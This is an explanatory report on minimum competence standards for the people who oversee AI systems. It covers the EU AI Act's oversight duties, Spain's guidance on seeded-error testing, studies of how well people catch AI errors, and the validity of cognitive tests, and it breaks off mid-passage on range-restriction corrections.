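# Minimum competence standards for the people who oversee advanced AI

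## What AI overseers do and what the law requires of them

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning people to watch an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. Overseers judge the system's outputs, correct or override them, stop the system, or grade its answers during training. The AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, requires this oversight when AI is used in areas like hiring, education and border control. AI developers also depend on oversight because they train their models partly on human grades.

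A minimum standard for AI overseers would set a level of tested ability, knowledge or performance below which a person may not hold the role. Its purpose would be to check that the people relied on to catch an AI's errors can catch them. Other fields often have similar checks. Air traffic controllers need a licence, and armies turn away recruits who score too low on an aptitude test.

Researchers are still working out what the role is. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harms less likely or less severe, so a person who approves every output does not provide effective oversight. The framework, which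 came out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, lists "Who is qualified to perform this oversight?" among the questions that still need an answer.

### Four kinds of overseer

A rater grades a model's outputs, and the developer uses the grades to train the model. In an opinion piece, *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you*, McClune (2026) says that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who read real users' prompts and grade the answers. A rater who can't tell a correct answer from a confident one rewards confidence, and the model may then favor confidence in conversations the rater never sees. McClune also cites a report by the news site 404 Media that several of these contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. The dismissals show that the contractors worked under a rule about how to grade, but they don't show how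 well anyone graded.

A reviewer decides whether to accept work that an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) has already finished. Devin, a coding agent from the company Cognition, can watch an engineering team's chat channel and start on a reported fault before anyone asks it to. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Cognition's Silas Alberti predicts that within a year or two 90% of agent sessions will be of this kind, with the agent finding a problem, searching the code and messaging an engineer with the fix. The figure comes from a vendor's customer story and deserves little weight, but engineers do face the situation it describes. They have to judge from the result alone whether a change they neither requested nor watched the agent make fixes the fault without causing another.

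An operator works with a system while it runs and can override or stop it. The guide to human oversight from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), gives the invented example of a smart insulin pump. The pump's software reads a patient's blood values and proposes the next dose, which a doctor must approve or adjust before the patient takes it. If a faulty sensor leads to a wrong dose, the doctor's review is the only safeguard. The guide calls this arrangement "human-in-the-loop" and generally recommends it for high-risk uses. It is more cautious about "human-on-the-loop" oversight, in which the system acts first and a person may reverse the action later, because some harms are hard to reverse.

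A person supervising many AI systems has more output than anyone could read. In August 2026 a small team at Anthropic set a group of its Claude agents to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The agents worked in parallel for eleven days, largely on their own, and produced about six billion tokens (the word fragments that language models write in) by Anthropic's count. People occasionally commented on priorities, but they wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, which stated the theorem. Lean caught the errors in the proof, but people still had to make the small, essential check that this line stated the right theorem.

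Most work has no such automatic checker. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line program over nearly 2,000 sessions. Reading the program once, at five seconds a line, would take about 139 hours. A supervisor in that position has to choose what to check, and skill at spotting errors is of little use if they check the wrong files.

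One person can hold several of these roles. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who uses a diagnostic system, overrides it on one scan, and reports the pattern of errors to the people who monitor the whole system. They themselves classify oversight by how far it is from the individual decision. Real-time oversight corrects one output, systemic oversight looks at many outputs over time and may lead to retraining, and compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. Under either classification, a minimum standard would have to apply to the task, because it is hard to tell from a job title which errors its holder must catch.

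The same framework breaks monitoring into steps. The relevant information must reach the overseer, who must notice it and interpret it correctly. The overseer then needs the authority and the skill to intervene, and an intervention has to be feasible in the time left. A minimum competence standard could address only the parts of this that depend on the person, because the rest depends on the interface, the workload and the employer. An entry test would not fix a screen that hides a critical reading, for example.

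### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The Act's oversight rules apply to two groups of "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists areas of use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. Annex I lists product-safety laws, and an AI system can be high-risk if it is a product under those laws or a safety component of one. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to the classification, so a company cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a person to the process. The guidelines treat oversight as something the Act requires of systems already in the class.

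Two articles divide the work. Article 14 concerns the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. Article 26 concerns the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14(4), the provider must supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance;
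- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or halt it safely, for instance with a stop button.

The list describes a demanding job, and the first three items in particular are mental work that some people will do much better than others. But the duty concerns the system's design, so a provider meets it by building a system that a suitable person could oversee, with readable outputs and a working stop button. Article 26 covers whether the person overseeing the system is suitable.

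According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act obliges deployers to assign human oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article doesn't define "necessary", and Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources. A hospital could meet the requirement with an examination, a training day or a manager's judgement that someone is competent.

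Neither article names a test or a score. The only number Article 14 sets for overseers applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, and both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The two-person rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A second checker helps catch errors when the two people make different mistakes, so adding one does little if both lack the same skill.

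Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a paper on liability law, reads Article 14 as a capability standard, under which a human must be able to override the system and not just be present. A regulator can see that the deployer assigned and trained somebody, but Bauer calls such procedure a poor proxy for capability. The paper cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee-ligament tears from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance, although nobody would question their training. Bauer runs a compliance firm and so has a commercial interest in the problem, but the gap between assigning a person and knowing what that person can do is plain from the text of the Act.

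The high-risk duties do not yet apply. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, they are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. A system already on the market by its date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore keep using an older hiring system for years without any duty under Article 26 to show that its overseers are competent.

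The articles also do not cover some of the overseers described above. Article 14 deals with oversight of high-risk systems "during the period in which they are in use", which leaves out the rater who grades outputs in training. The engineer who reviews an agent's code is covered only if that code is part of a high-risk use. Both may influence far more people than the doctor with the insulin pump, the kind of overseer the drafters had in mind.

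### The weaker duty in Article 4

Article 4 sets a broader rule on competence, which has applied since February 2025 to providers and deployers of AI systems, high-risk or not. The rule concerns "AI literacy", which the Act defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding that let people deploy AI in an informed way and be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

The 2026 amendment rewrote the article, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints the old and new versions together. The old version required organisations to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who operate or use AI. Nobody had defined a sufficient level, but the wording implied that one existed. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and a new sentence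 says they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

The recitals, which give the law's reasons, explain the change. Stakeholders had reported that a strict duty to ensure a sufficient level did not suit every kind of organisation, and the European Parliament and Council also point to data showing an extra compliance burden, particularly for smaller firms. That worry is reasonable for a rule that reached any small business whose staff used AI at work, but it has less force for someone who approves insulin doses. The legislators left Articles 14 and 26 as they were, so a deployer of a high-risk system still has to assign competent people. The change removed the Act's only general reference to a level that staff should reach.

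### What the Spanish guideline adds

AESIA's guide comes closest to a check on whether an overseer can do the job. The guide, dated December 2025, is not binding, and the agency intends to update it now that the amendment has passed. It recommends training everyone who deals with a high-risk system in the system's design, its monitoring screens and the organisation's procedures for managing risk. It also recommends evaluating whether people have absorbed the training. In the insulin case, the evaluation is continuous, with special attention whenever there is a new version of the model or the data.

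The guide also proposes a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs in a test environment with data like those of real use. The provider builds the mode into the system. The deployer runs it before launch and again as a training exercise, and studies how people respond. In the insulin pump example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. To pass, the doctor has to spot the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. In a second example, an official who grants public aid has to notice that a proposed payment doesn't fit a family's income and needs. AESIA confines the mode to test environments because a deliberate error in live use could lead to a real mistake.

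Known mistakes of this kind are called seeded errors. They test whether a doctor checks the AI's output, which is what the law is meant to ensure. A written exam on automation bias shows only that the doctor has heard of it. The insulin example also shows that knowing about AI is not enough, since a doctor who cannot work out the correct dose fails however well they understand the software.

However, the guide does not set a standard. It does not specify how many errors to plant, how hard they should be to detect, what share an overseer must catch, or what happens to an overseer who misses them all. It also does not mention overseers who wrongly reject correct outputs. An overseer who rejects every output will catch every planted error but be useless, so a fair test must also include correct outputs.

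### Whether anyone sets a cognitive minimum

A cognitive minimum would be the lowest acceptable score on a test of reasoning or of general mental ability, which is the ability that different kinds of cognitive tests all measure. Articles 4, 14 and 26 set no such minimum, and neither do the 2026 amendment and the Spanish guide. Gaube and colleagues offer organisations a template with a space for the knowledge, skills and abilities that overseers need, but whoever fills it in decides the level. McClune complains that nobody says exactly who the human in the loop is, and on this point her complaint is true of the EU texts.

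This finding covers only EU rules. Laws elsewhere may differ, and so may the screening that AI developers apply to their own raters and reviewers. The Act provides for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and a European technical standard on logging, transparency and human oversight is in preparation. Either could define "competence" more precisely.

### Terms for measuring people

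Any definition of competence has to start with what is being measured, which can be knowledge, skill or ability. *Knowledge* is what a person has learned, such as the normal range of an insulin dose. *Skill* is what a person can do through practice, such as quickly spotting an odd value in a chart. *Ability* is a more general capacity, such as reasoning through a case that no manual covers. Training improves knowledge and skill fairly directly but changes ability much less, so employers tend to teach knowledge and skill and select people for ability. The Act's definition of AI literacy names skills, knowledge and understanding. "Competence" in Article 26 is broad enough to cover all of these, as well as ability.

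Test scores mean little until they are compared with other people's. A *percentile* gives a person's rank in a reference group. Someone at the 30th percentile did as well as or better than about 30% of the group. The *standard deviation* measures how widely scores spread around the average. When scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average, and a person one standard deviation below it is at about the 16th percentile. Percentiles are closer together near the middle of the curve, so moving from the 50th to the 60th takes a quarter of a standard deviation, while moving from the 89th to the 99th takes more than one.

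A *correlation* expresses how closely two measures go together, from -1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect one). If a test correlates 0.5 with job performance, people who score one standard deviation above average on the test will perform, on average, half a standard deviation above average in the job. Many individuals will do better or worse, so even a useful test will be wrong about some people.

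A *cut score* is the score that separates those who pass from those who fail. Wherever it is set, some people who pass will be bad at the job and some who fail would have been good at it. Raising the cut score reduces the first kind of error and increases the second.

The US military has required a minimum score on a test of general aptitude for decades, and much of the evidence on the effects of minimum standards comes from there. The test is the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), which since 1976 has been computed from a longer set of tests, the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB). The current version uses the battery's tests of arithmetic reasoning, mathematics knowledge, word knowledge and paragraph comprehension. Scores are percentiles from 1 to 99, which the military groups into categories. The right-hand column below gives each category in standard deviations (SD),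 assuming a bell curve.

| AFQT category | Percentile | Approximate distance from the average |
|---|---|---|
| I | 93–99 | more than 1.4 SD above |
| II | 65–92 | 0.4 to 1.4 SD above |
| IIIA | 50–64 | average to 0.4 SD above |
| IIIB | 31–49 | 0.5 SD below to average |
| IV | 10–30 | 1.3 to 0.5 SD below |
| V | 1–9 | more than 1.3 SD below |

The categories differ in width, and their borders do not mark natural breaks in ability. A recruit at the 30th percentile is in Category IV and one at the 31st is in Category IIIB, although the two are practically indistinguishable and might well change places if tested on another day.

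## How overseers' performance is measured and who does well

A test for overseers is useful only if the people who score well on it also oversee well. To check this, researchers need a criterion, which is a separate measure of how well people perform on the job. They give the test to a group of overseers, measure each person's performance, and calculate the correlation between the two, which psychologists call the validity coefficient. A bad criterion makes this coefficient misleading. For example, if researchers judged overseers by how confident they felt, the test with the highest coefficient would be the one that best identified confident people.

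Most of the measures readily available to employers are bad criteria. The easiest to record is whether a named person held the role and signed off the outputs, but someone who approves everything unread meets this measure perfectly. Paying for good work does not guarantee that people check the AI's output either. In the two studies in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who had advice from an AI could win a bonus for the best response. When the AI's text left out important details, their responses did too. Many had copied the AI, and 53% of responses in one study and 25% in the other closely matched its text.

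Confidence is no better a measure of performance. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions. An assertion is a line of code stating something that should be true at that point in the program, for instance that a price is never negative. The programmers were right about 74% of the correct assertions and only 49% of the incorrect ones, yet they reported similar confidence in both, so an employer could not have told from their confidence that they were missing incorrect assertions.

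Time logged is a more plausible measure of an overseer's performance, because careful checking takes time. But it shows only that the overseer had the chance to check, and an employer who rewards hours at the screen will get longer hours but not necessarily more careful checking.

A sound measure of overseers' performance counts how many of the AI's errors they correct and how many correct outputs they leave alone. Both counts require cases in which somebody already knows the right answer, and such cases are rare in ordinary work.

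### Checklists and direct tests

Regulators face the same choice between measuring what is easy to record and measuring what matters. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check whether a company meets the AI Act's oversight rules. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that the overseer has heard about automation bias and had training, and that the system has a stop button. In the second, an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice faulty outputs, step in when they should, and override the system correctly.

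The checklist is cheap, but a company can satisfy every item while its overseers miss most errors. Auditors could also keep adding items indefinitely, such as a particular skill or a maximum shift length. The empirical test measures what the law is meant to ensure, but it costs much more and requires people trained to run such studies. Results from one setting may not hold in another, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the test, for example after each software update or change of staff.

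Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist, followed by an empirical test where the checklist gives an unclear result. But when a checklist fails, it is likely to give a clear result that is wrong. A company with full training records and poor overseers would pass the checklist and never be tested. Testing a random sample of the companies that pass would deal with this.

Some kinds of oversight cannot be tested reliably. No system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so researchers cannot always say whether someone overseeing a hiring system was right to overrule it. It is much easier to score whether an overseer caught a wrong insulin dose or a fault in a program. Tests that plant errors for overseers to find, like the one Spain's supervisory agency proposes, will therefore suit some jobs better than others.

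Tests also need a fair number of seeded errors. An overseer who catches 60% of errors in the long run will score between 40% and 80% about nine times in ten on a test with 10 equally hard errors. With 100 errors, the range narrows to roughly 52% to 68%. A test with few errors is enough to identify someone who catches almost nothing, but not to reliably separate a fair overseer from a good one.

### The arithmetic of taking advice

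A criterion also has to combine the errors an overseer catches with the correct outputs the overseer wrongly rejects. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula for doing this. It applies to a choice between two answers, such as whether a skin lesion is cancerous, in which the person forms a view and then sees the AI's answer. Four quantities go into it:

- pH is the person's accuracy when working alone.
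- pAI is the AI's accuracy.
- HR, the hit rate, is the share of correct AI advice that the person accepts.
- FAR, the false-alarm rate, is the share of wrong AI advice that the person accepts.

HR and FAR count only the cases in which the person and the AI disagree, because the formula assumes that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it. The accuracy of the person with the AI is then:

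**accuracy = pH·pAI + pH(1 − pAI)(1 − FAR) + (1 − pH)pAI·HR**

Each term covers one way to reach the right answer. In pH·pAI, both the person and the AI are right from the start. In pH(1 − pAI)(1 − FAR), the person is right, the AI is wrong, and the person rejects its advice. In (1 − pH)pAI·HR, the person is wrong, the AI is right, and the person accepts its advice. When both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer, so nothing prompts either to change it.

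If a person is right 70% of the time, an AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, then in 100 cases both will be right in 63, only the AI in 27, only the person in 7, and neither in 3. Suppose the person accepts the AI's advice in 80% of the cases where only the AI is right (the hit rate) and in 40% of the cases where only the person is right (the false-alarm rate). The person's final answer will then be right in 63 + 21.6 + 4.2 = 88.8 cases. That is worse than the AI alone, even though the person accepts good advice twice as often as bad. With a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, the result is 63 + 24.3 + 5.6 = 92.9 cases, which is better than the AI alone.

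An overseer improves on the AI only by catching more errors than the number of correct answers they reject. Here there are 7 catchable errors and 27 correct answers, so even an overseer who caught all 7 errors would need to accept more than 74% of the correct answers (a hit rate above 0.74) to improve on the AI.

Berger and colleagues also estimated how people weigh advice in practice, using more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people from ten datasets. The datasets cover skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfake videos, news headlines, online reviews and predictions of rearrest. The AI was right 77% of the time, and people disagreed with it in about a third of cases. When they disagreed, they accepted 34% of its correct advice and about 20% of its wrong advice. The table applies those rates, and four invented pairs of rates, to the person and the AI in the example.

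| Overseer | HR | FAR | Accuracy | AI errors let through, per 100 cases | Correct AI answers rejected, per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1 | 1 | 0.900 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Weaker judge of advice | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.888 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Better judge of advice | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.929 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| Average rates from Berger and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.778 | 4.4 | 17.8 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 0.700 | 3.0 | 27.0 |

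The top two rows show a problem with using accuracy as the criterion. The overseer who accepts everything is more accurate than the weaker judge of advice, but catches no errors. The weaker judge prevents 4.2 of the AI's errors per 100 cases and introduces 5.4 new ones. If a missed error does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a needless override, as it easily could with an insulin pump, the weaker judge is the better overseer. A single accuracy score counts both kinds of mistake equally, so whoever sets a minimum standard has to decide how much worse one is than the other.

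Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people tell a signal from noise, can use the same two rates to separate ability from habit. It converts each rate into a distance along a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. The difference between the two distances, d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well a person tells good advice from bad. It is about 1.1 for the weaker judge in the table and 2.1 for the better one, but only about 0.4 for the average rates in the ten datasets. A second measure, the response bias, shows how readily a person accepts advice of any quality. On average, people leaned strongly towards keeping their own answer, although the AI was usually more accurate. Telling people how reliable the AI is might correct this bias, but it would not teach them to recognise a wrong answer.

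In five of the datasets, the same people had judged the same cases with and without AI, so Berger and colleagues could sort them into thirds by their unaided accuracy. Those who did better alone also did better with AI, but the three groups did not differ systematically in how well they told good advice from bad. In the formula, the stronger performers' advantage came from a higher pH. This supports testing overseers on the task itself without the AI. However, part of the link between unaided and aided accuracy comes from the study design, because in some of these studies people gave their aided answer by revising their unaided answer to the same case.

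The formula optimistically assumes that the person's errors and the AI's are unrelated. Berger and colleagues tested an arrangement in which a person and the AI answer separately, and a second person who has not seen the AI's answer settles any disagreement. In these disagreements, the second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where the AI was right, but also in 53% of the cases where it was wrong. People tend to make mistakes on the same cases as the AI, so they can catch fewer of its errors than the formula implies.

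The tiebreaker arrangement was still more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points on average, because the AI was right so often. It needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. It relies on skill at the task and hardly at all on skill at weighing advice, which changes what a test should measure. But oversight exists for the cases where the AI is wrong, and in those cases the arrangement did worse than ordinary advice.

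### Defects that passed the checks

Reviewing finished work is harder than choosing between two answers, because the output may be long and nothing marks where an error might be. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of review with 36 people who used a coding agent to complete short Python tasks. The participants were 19 to 35 years old. Six rated themselves as beginner programmers, 23 as intermediate and 7 as advanced.

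Each participant did six tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with an obvious defect for another, and code with a silent defect for the third. Participants had to run a set of automatic checks before handing over the work. Only the obvious defect made the checks fail. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

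In one task, an agent wrote code to add up what the members of a gym-like business owed, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, but testing a charge together with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate was 16.7% among beginners, 39.1% among intermediates and 57.1% among advanced programmers. The rank correlation between self-rated skill and success was 0.34 (p = .041). If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would occur about 4% of the time. Experience with AI agents, including often handing them whole tasks, had no detectable link to success.

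These figures favour testing overseers for skill in the subject over familiarity with AI, but they are fragile because they come from so few cases. Beginners caught 2 of 12 defects and advanced programmers caught 8 of 14. One more catch by a beginner would have raised that group's rate to 25%. Participants also rated their own skill, and some people rate themselves more generously than others. A programming test might predict success better than the self-ratings did, but this study cannot show by how much. Each participant also faced only two silent defects, which is too few to grade individuals.

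After each task, participants rated out of 5 how confident they were that the code met every requirement. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 failures that had a rating (79%). After they saw their results following the first round, their average confidence on the tasks with silent defects went from 4.17 to 4.09, a difference that could easily be chance.

Time on task was more informative. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Time on task therefore has some value as a warning sign, since a very quick approval deserves a second look. The difference does not show that more time would have helped those who missed the defect, because finding and repairing a fault itself takes time. Typing was a poor guide to effort. The keyboard was idle for 62% of the time on successful tasks and 43% on unsuccessful ones, perhaps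 because people had stopped to read and think. Eye-tracking and heart data were not reliable indicators of who was overseeing well.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were of some use, but only for comparing a person's own checks with each other. Those who caught one silent defect and missed the other generally felt they had been more thorough on the one they caught. But people who gave higher ratings overall did not necessarily check more. The ratings might help a person notice a careless day, but an employer could not use them to choose between candidates.

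The researchers also traced where the checking failed. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did more than run the required checks. In 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to review its own code. In 40 cases the participant examined a risk specific to the task, and 35 of those attempts produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. In 5 of those 35, the participant had the evidence on screen but did not recognize what it meant.

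A test could assess each of these steps separately, because an overseer may be able to think of what might go wrong but not read a result correctly, or the reverse. A written exam could test the reading of results fairly easily by showing candidates some results and asking what they mean. Testing whether candidates can think of what might go wrong needs a work sample, in which they do a representative piece of the job, because a written question about refunds, for example, would give away that refunds are the problem.

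Two further results affect how to set a pass mark. Success varied from 8% to 75% depending on the defect, so a score of 50% could be excellent on one set of seeded errors and poor on another. An organisation comparing overseers would have to give them the same errors, or errors it had already shown to be equally difficult. The share of silent defects people resolved also rose between the rounds, from 27.8% to 51.4%, after they had seen their results. They checked about as often as before but did it better. Some had realised that the tasks contained traps, which suggests that scores on a test with seeded errors depend partly on whether people know the errors have been planted.

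Such alertness may fade. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, an examination score will overstate how many defects the same person catches in ordinary work, when the AI has been right for hours.

### Who does well with an AI

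Radiology was one of the first fields to study who gains most from AI. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed 140 radiologists who judged chest X-rays with and without AI. For each of 15 conditions, the radiologists estimated the probability that the patient had it, and the researchers measured how far each estimate was from the true figure on a scale of 0 to 100. Years of experience, specialising in the chest and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit. The accuracy of the AI's prediction mattered more, since inaccurate predictions made the radiologists' assessments worse.

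Unaided skill did not predict the benefit either, once Yu and colleagues measured the two on separate cases. The strong link they had found using the same cases for both was no longer statistically significant. Some radiologists do badly on a set of cases through bad luck. Their luck will usually be closer to average when they judge the cases again with AI, so they will seem to have gained from it. Using the same cases therefore makes AI seem to help weak radiologists most, even if it helps everyone equally. An employer who retrains the lowest-scoring overseers and then retests them can likewise overestimate the effect of the training, because some would have improved without it.

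Later evidence is mixed. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, compared readers by experience in 13 studies. In several of them, less experienced readers gained more from AI assistance. In one study, 18 readers looked for lung nodules, and with AI assistance those with under five years of experience found about as many as those with ten years or more. But many of the studies had only one reader in an experience group, so the comparison may reflect a few individuals.

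The 2024 study is compatible with skill mattering when choosing overseers. The study measured who gains from AI, while a minimum standard concerns how well a person performs with its help. If AI helps strong and weak radiologists by similar amounts, the strong ones still perform better afterwards. The differences in benefit were also small compared with the differences in skill. AI reduced the error of the radiologist it helped most by 1.4 points and increased that of the one it harmed most by 1.3, whereas unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. However, the result counts against using years of experience to decide who needs AI or who can be trusted with it.

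Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, asked whether working well with AI is a skill of its own. They analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Both models are far behind today's best. People got 55.5% right alone. GPT-4o raised this by an estimated 24 percentage points and Llama by 16, although Llama got only 39% right by itself.

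The researchers estimated two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI, adjusting for question difficulty. A model with two abilities predicted people's answers better than a model with one. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34 across the whole group and 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone, whose solo ability was easier to estimate.

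The higher figure is probably the better guide for selection. It means that a test of unaided skill would predict a good deal about performance with AI, but even at the top of that figure's uncertainty range, 38% of the variation in ability with AI was unrelated to solo ability. This is a reason to test candidates both with and without the AI. The data cannot yet support a score for any one person, because most participants answered only a few questions in each condition, and Riedl and Weidmann do not claim that they can.

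They suggest that part of the second ability is theory of mind, the capacity to reason about what someone else knows. An AI model rated each participant's messages for signs that the writer was considering what the chatbot knew and needed to be told. People with higher ratings did better with AI but not clearly better alone. This evidence is far too weak to justify turning candidates away, because the uncertainty interval for the effect only just excludes zero, and people who write clear messages may get good answers without any special insight into the chatbot.

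People chatting with an AI can ask questions and work towards an answer, while many overseers must accept or reject a finished output. Riedl and Weidmann examined the overseers' situation in a second dataset, in which 1,621 people answered questions either alone or with AI advice and explanations they could not discuss. On every question the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than those working alone. The gains from the advice came almost entirely from deferring to the AI when it was right.

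People in this dataset differed almost as much in how far they deferred to the AI as in their own judgement. This makes it harder to design a test, because the best amount of deference depends on how good the AI is. In the earlier example, the person who accepts everything scores 0.900 and the weaker judge of advice scores 0.888. If the AI's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, their scores fall to 0.700 and 0.784 respectively. A test with a very reliable AI would favour the person who accepts everything, who would be the wrong choice once the AI ran into unfamiliar cases. Reporting the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately would show the difference.

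Overseers could also be selected for thinking style, but the main result on it is hard to interpret. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-produced plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error. The study mainly compared prompts that make people stop and think, such as a question about what the AI had assumed. Participants also filled in a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to consider evidence against one's own view. Those who scored higher appeared to be less accurate. Each extra point on the six-point scale was associated with 28% lower odds of a correct judgement.

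The statistical model behind the finding that open-minded people were less accurate conflicts with the study's raw results. In the raw data, people asked about assumptions were the most accurate of the four groups and people asked "what if" questions were the least accurate, but the model puts the four groups in the opposite order. It also makes the tasks with seeded errors look easier, although people did worse on them. The most likely explanation is that right and wrong answers were swapped in the analysis, in which case open-minded people were more accurate. Until somebody checks the coding, the finding is not a reason to choose overseers for open-mindedness or against it.

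None of these studies measured general mental ability directly. Dissanayake and colleagues asked programmers to rate their own skill, Ghosh and colleagues used questionnaires about thinking style, and Yu and colleagues measured accuracy at reading X-rays. Riedl and Weidmann came closest by using mathematics and physics problems, which require reasoning but also depend on schooling. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) notes that researchers know little about how people differ in their ability to evaluate AI output.

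The missing study would not be hard to design. Researchers would give several hundred overseers a standard cognitive test and a test of knowledge in their field, then count the seeded errors they caught and the correct outputs they rejected. This would show whether the cognitive test predicts any differences in performance that the knowledge test does not. Until such a study is done, the case for a cognitive minimum has to rest on evidence from other jobs.

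## What cognitive tests predict about job performance

The studies of overseers described so far did not include a cognitive test, but psychologists have studied for a century how well such tests predict performance in other jobs. They agree that people who score higher tend to do better work, but not on how strong the link is. The best-known estimate of the correlation between general mental ability and job performance, from 1998, is 0.51, but the correlation is only 0.22 in a large analysis of recent studies. An employer might choose overseers mainly by a cognitive test if the first figure is right, but would treat the test as a modest aid if the second is. Much of the gap comes from how researchers adjust their raw results.

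### How a validity study works

In the simplest study design, an employer gives a test to job applicants and hires some of them without looking at the scores. After several months, supervisors rate how well each new employee works, and researchers correlate the ratings with the scores. The employer ignores the scores when hiring because rejecting every low scorer would make it impossible to find out how those people would have done.

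A predictive study tests applicants, hires them without regard to their scores, and later compares the scores with their job performance. Few employers will agree to this, so researchers usually run concurrent studies, which test people who already hold the job and compare the scores with current ratings of their work. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues examined collections of studies in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022). In most of these collections, about three-quarters or more of the studies were concurrent.

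The largest body of evidence comes from the US Employment Service, which ran more than 700 studies of its General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) over several decades. The people tested were mostly current employees, and their supervisors usually rated them on a standard form. The earlier studies averaged 75 people each. If the true correlation is 0.25, studies that small will typically find correlations anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.46 because of chance alone. Researchers therefore combine many studies in a meta-analysis, which gives larger studies more weight and averages out much of the chance variation.

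Supervisors' ratings are a doubtful measure of how well overseers do their job, because supervisors seldom see the errors an overseer misses. A test could therefore predict these ratings well but fail to identify the people who catch the most errors.

### Two corrections to the raw figure

The first correction deals with unreliable ratings. When two supervisors rate the same employees, their ratings typically correlate at about 0.60, because each has favourites and sees only part of the work. Even a perfect test could not predict one supervisor's quirks. Researchers therefore divide the correlation between test scores and ratings by the square root of the ratings' reliability to estimate how well the test predicts performance itself. This corrects for disagreement between supervisors, but not for any bias they share, such as a liking for confident people.

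The second correction deals with range restriction, the narrowing of scores in a group that an employer has already selected. Suppose a firm hires only the top half of applicants on a test. Its employees' scores now have a standard deviation only 60% as large as the applicants'. With so little difference left between employees' scores, other influences on performance loom larger and the correlation shrinks. The following formula estimates what it would be among all applicants:

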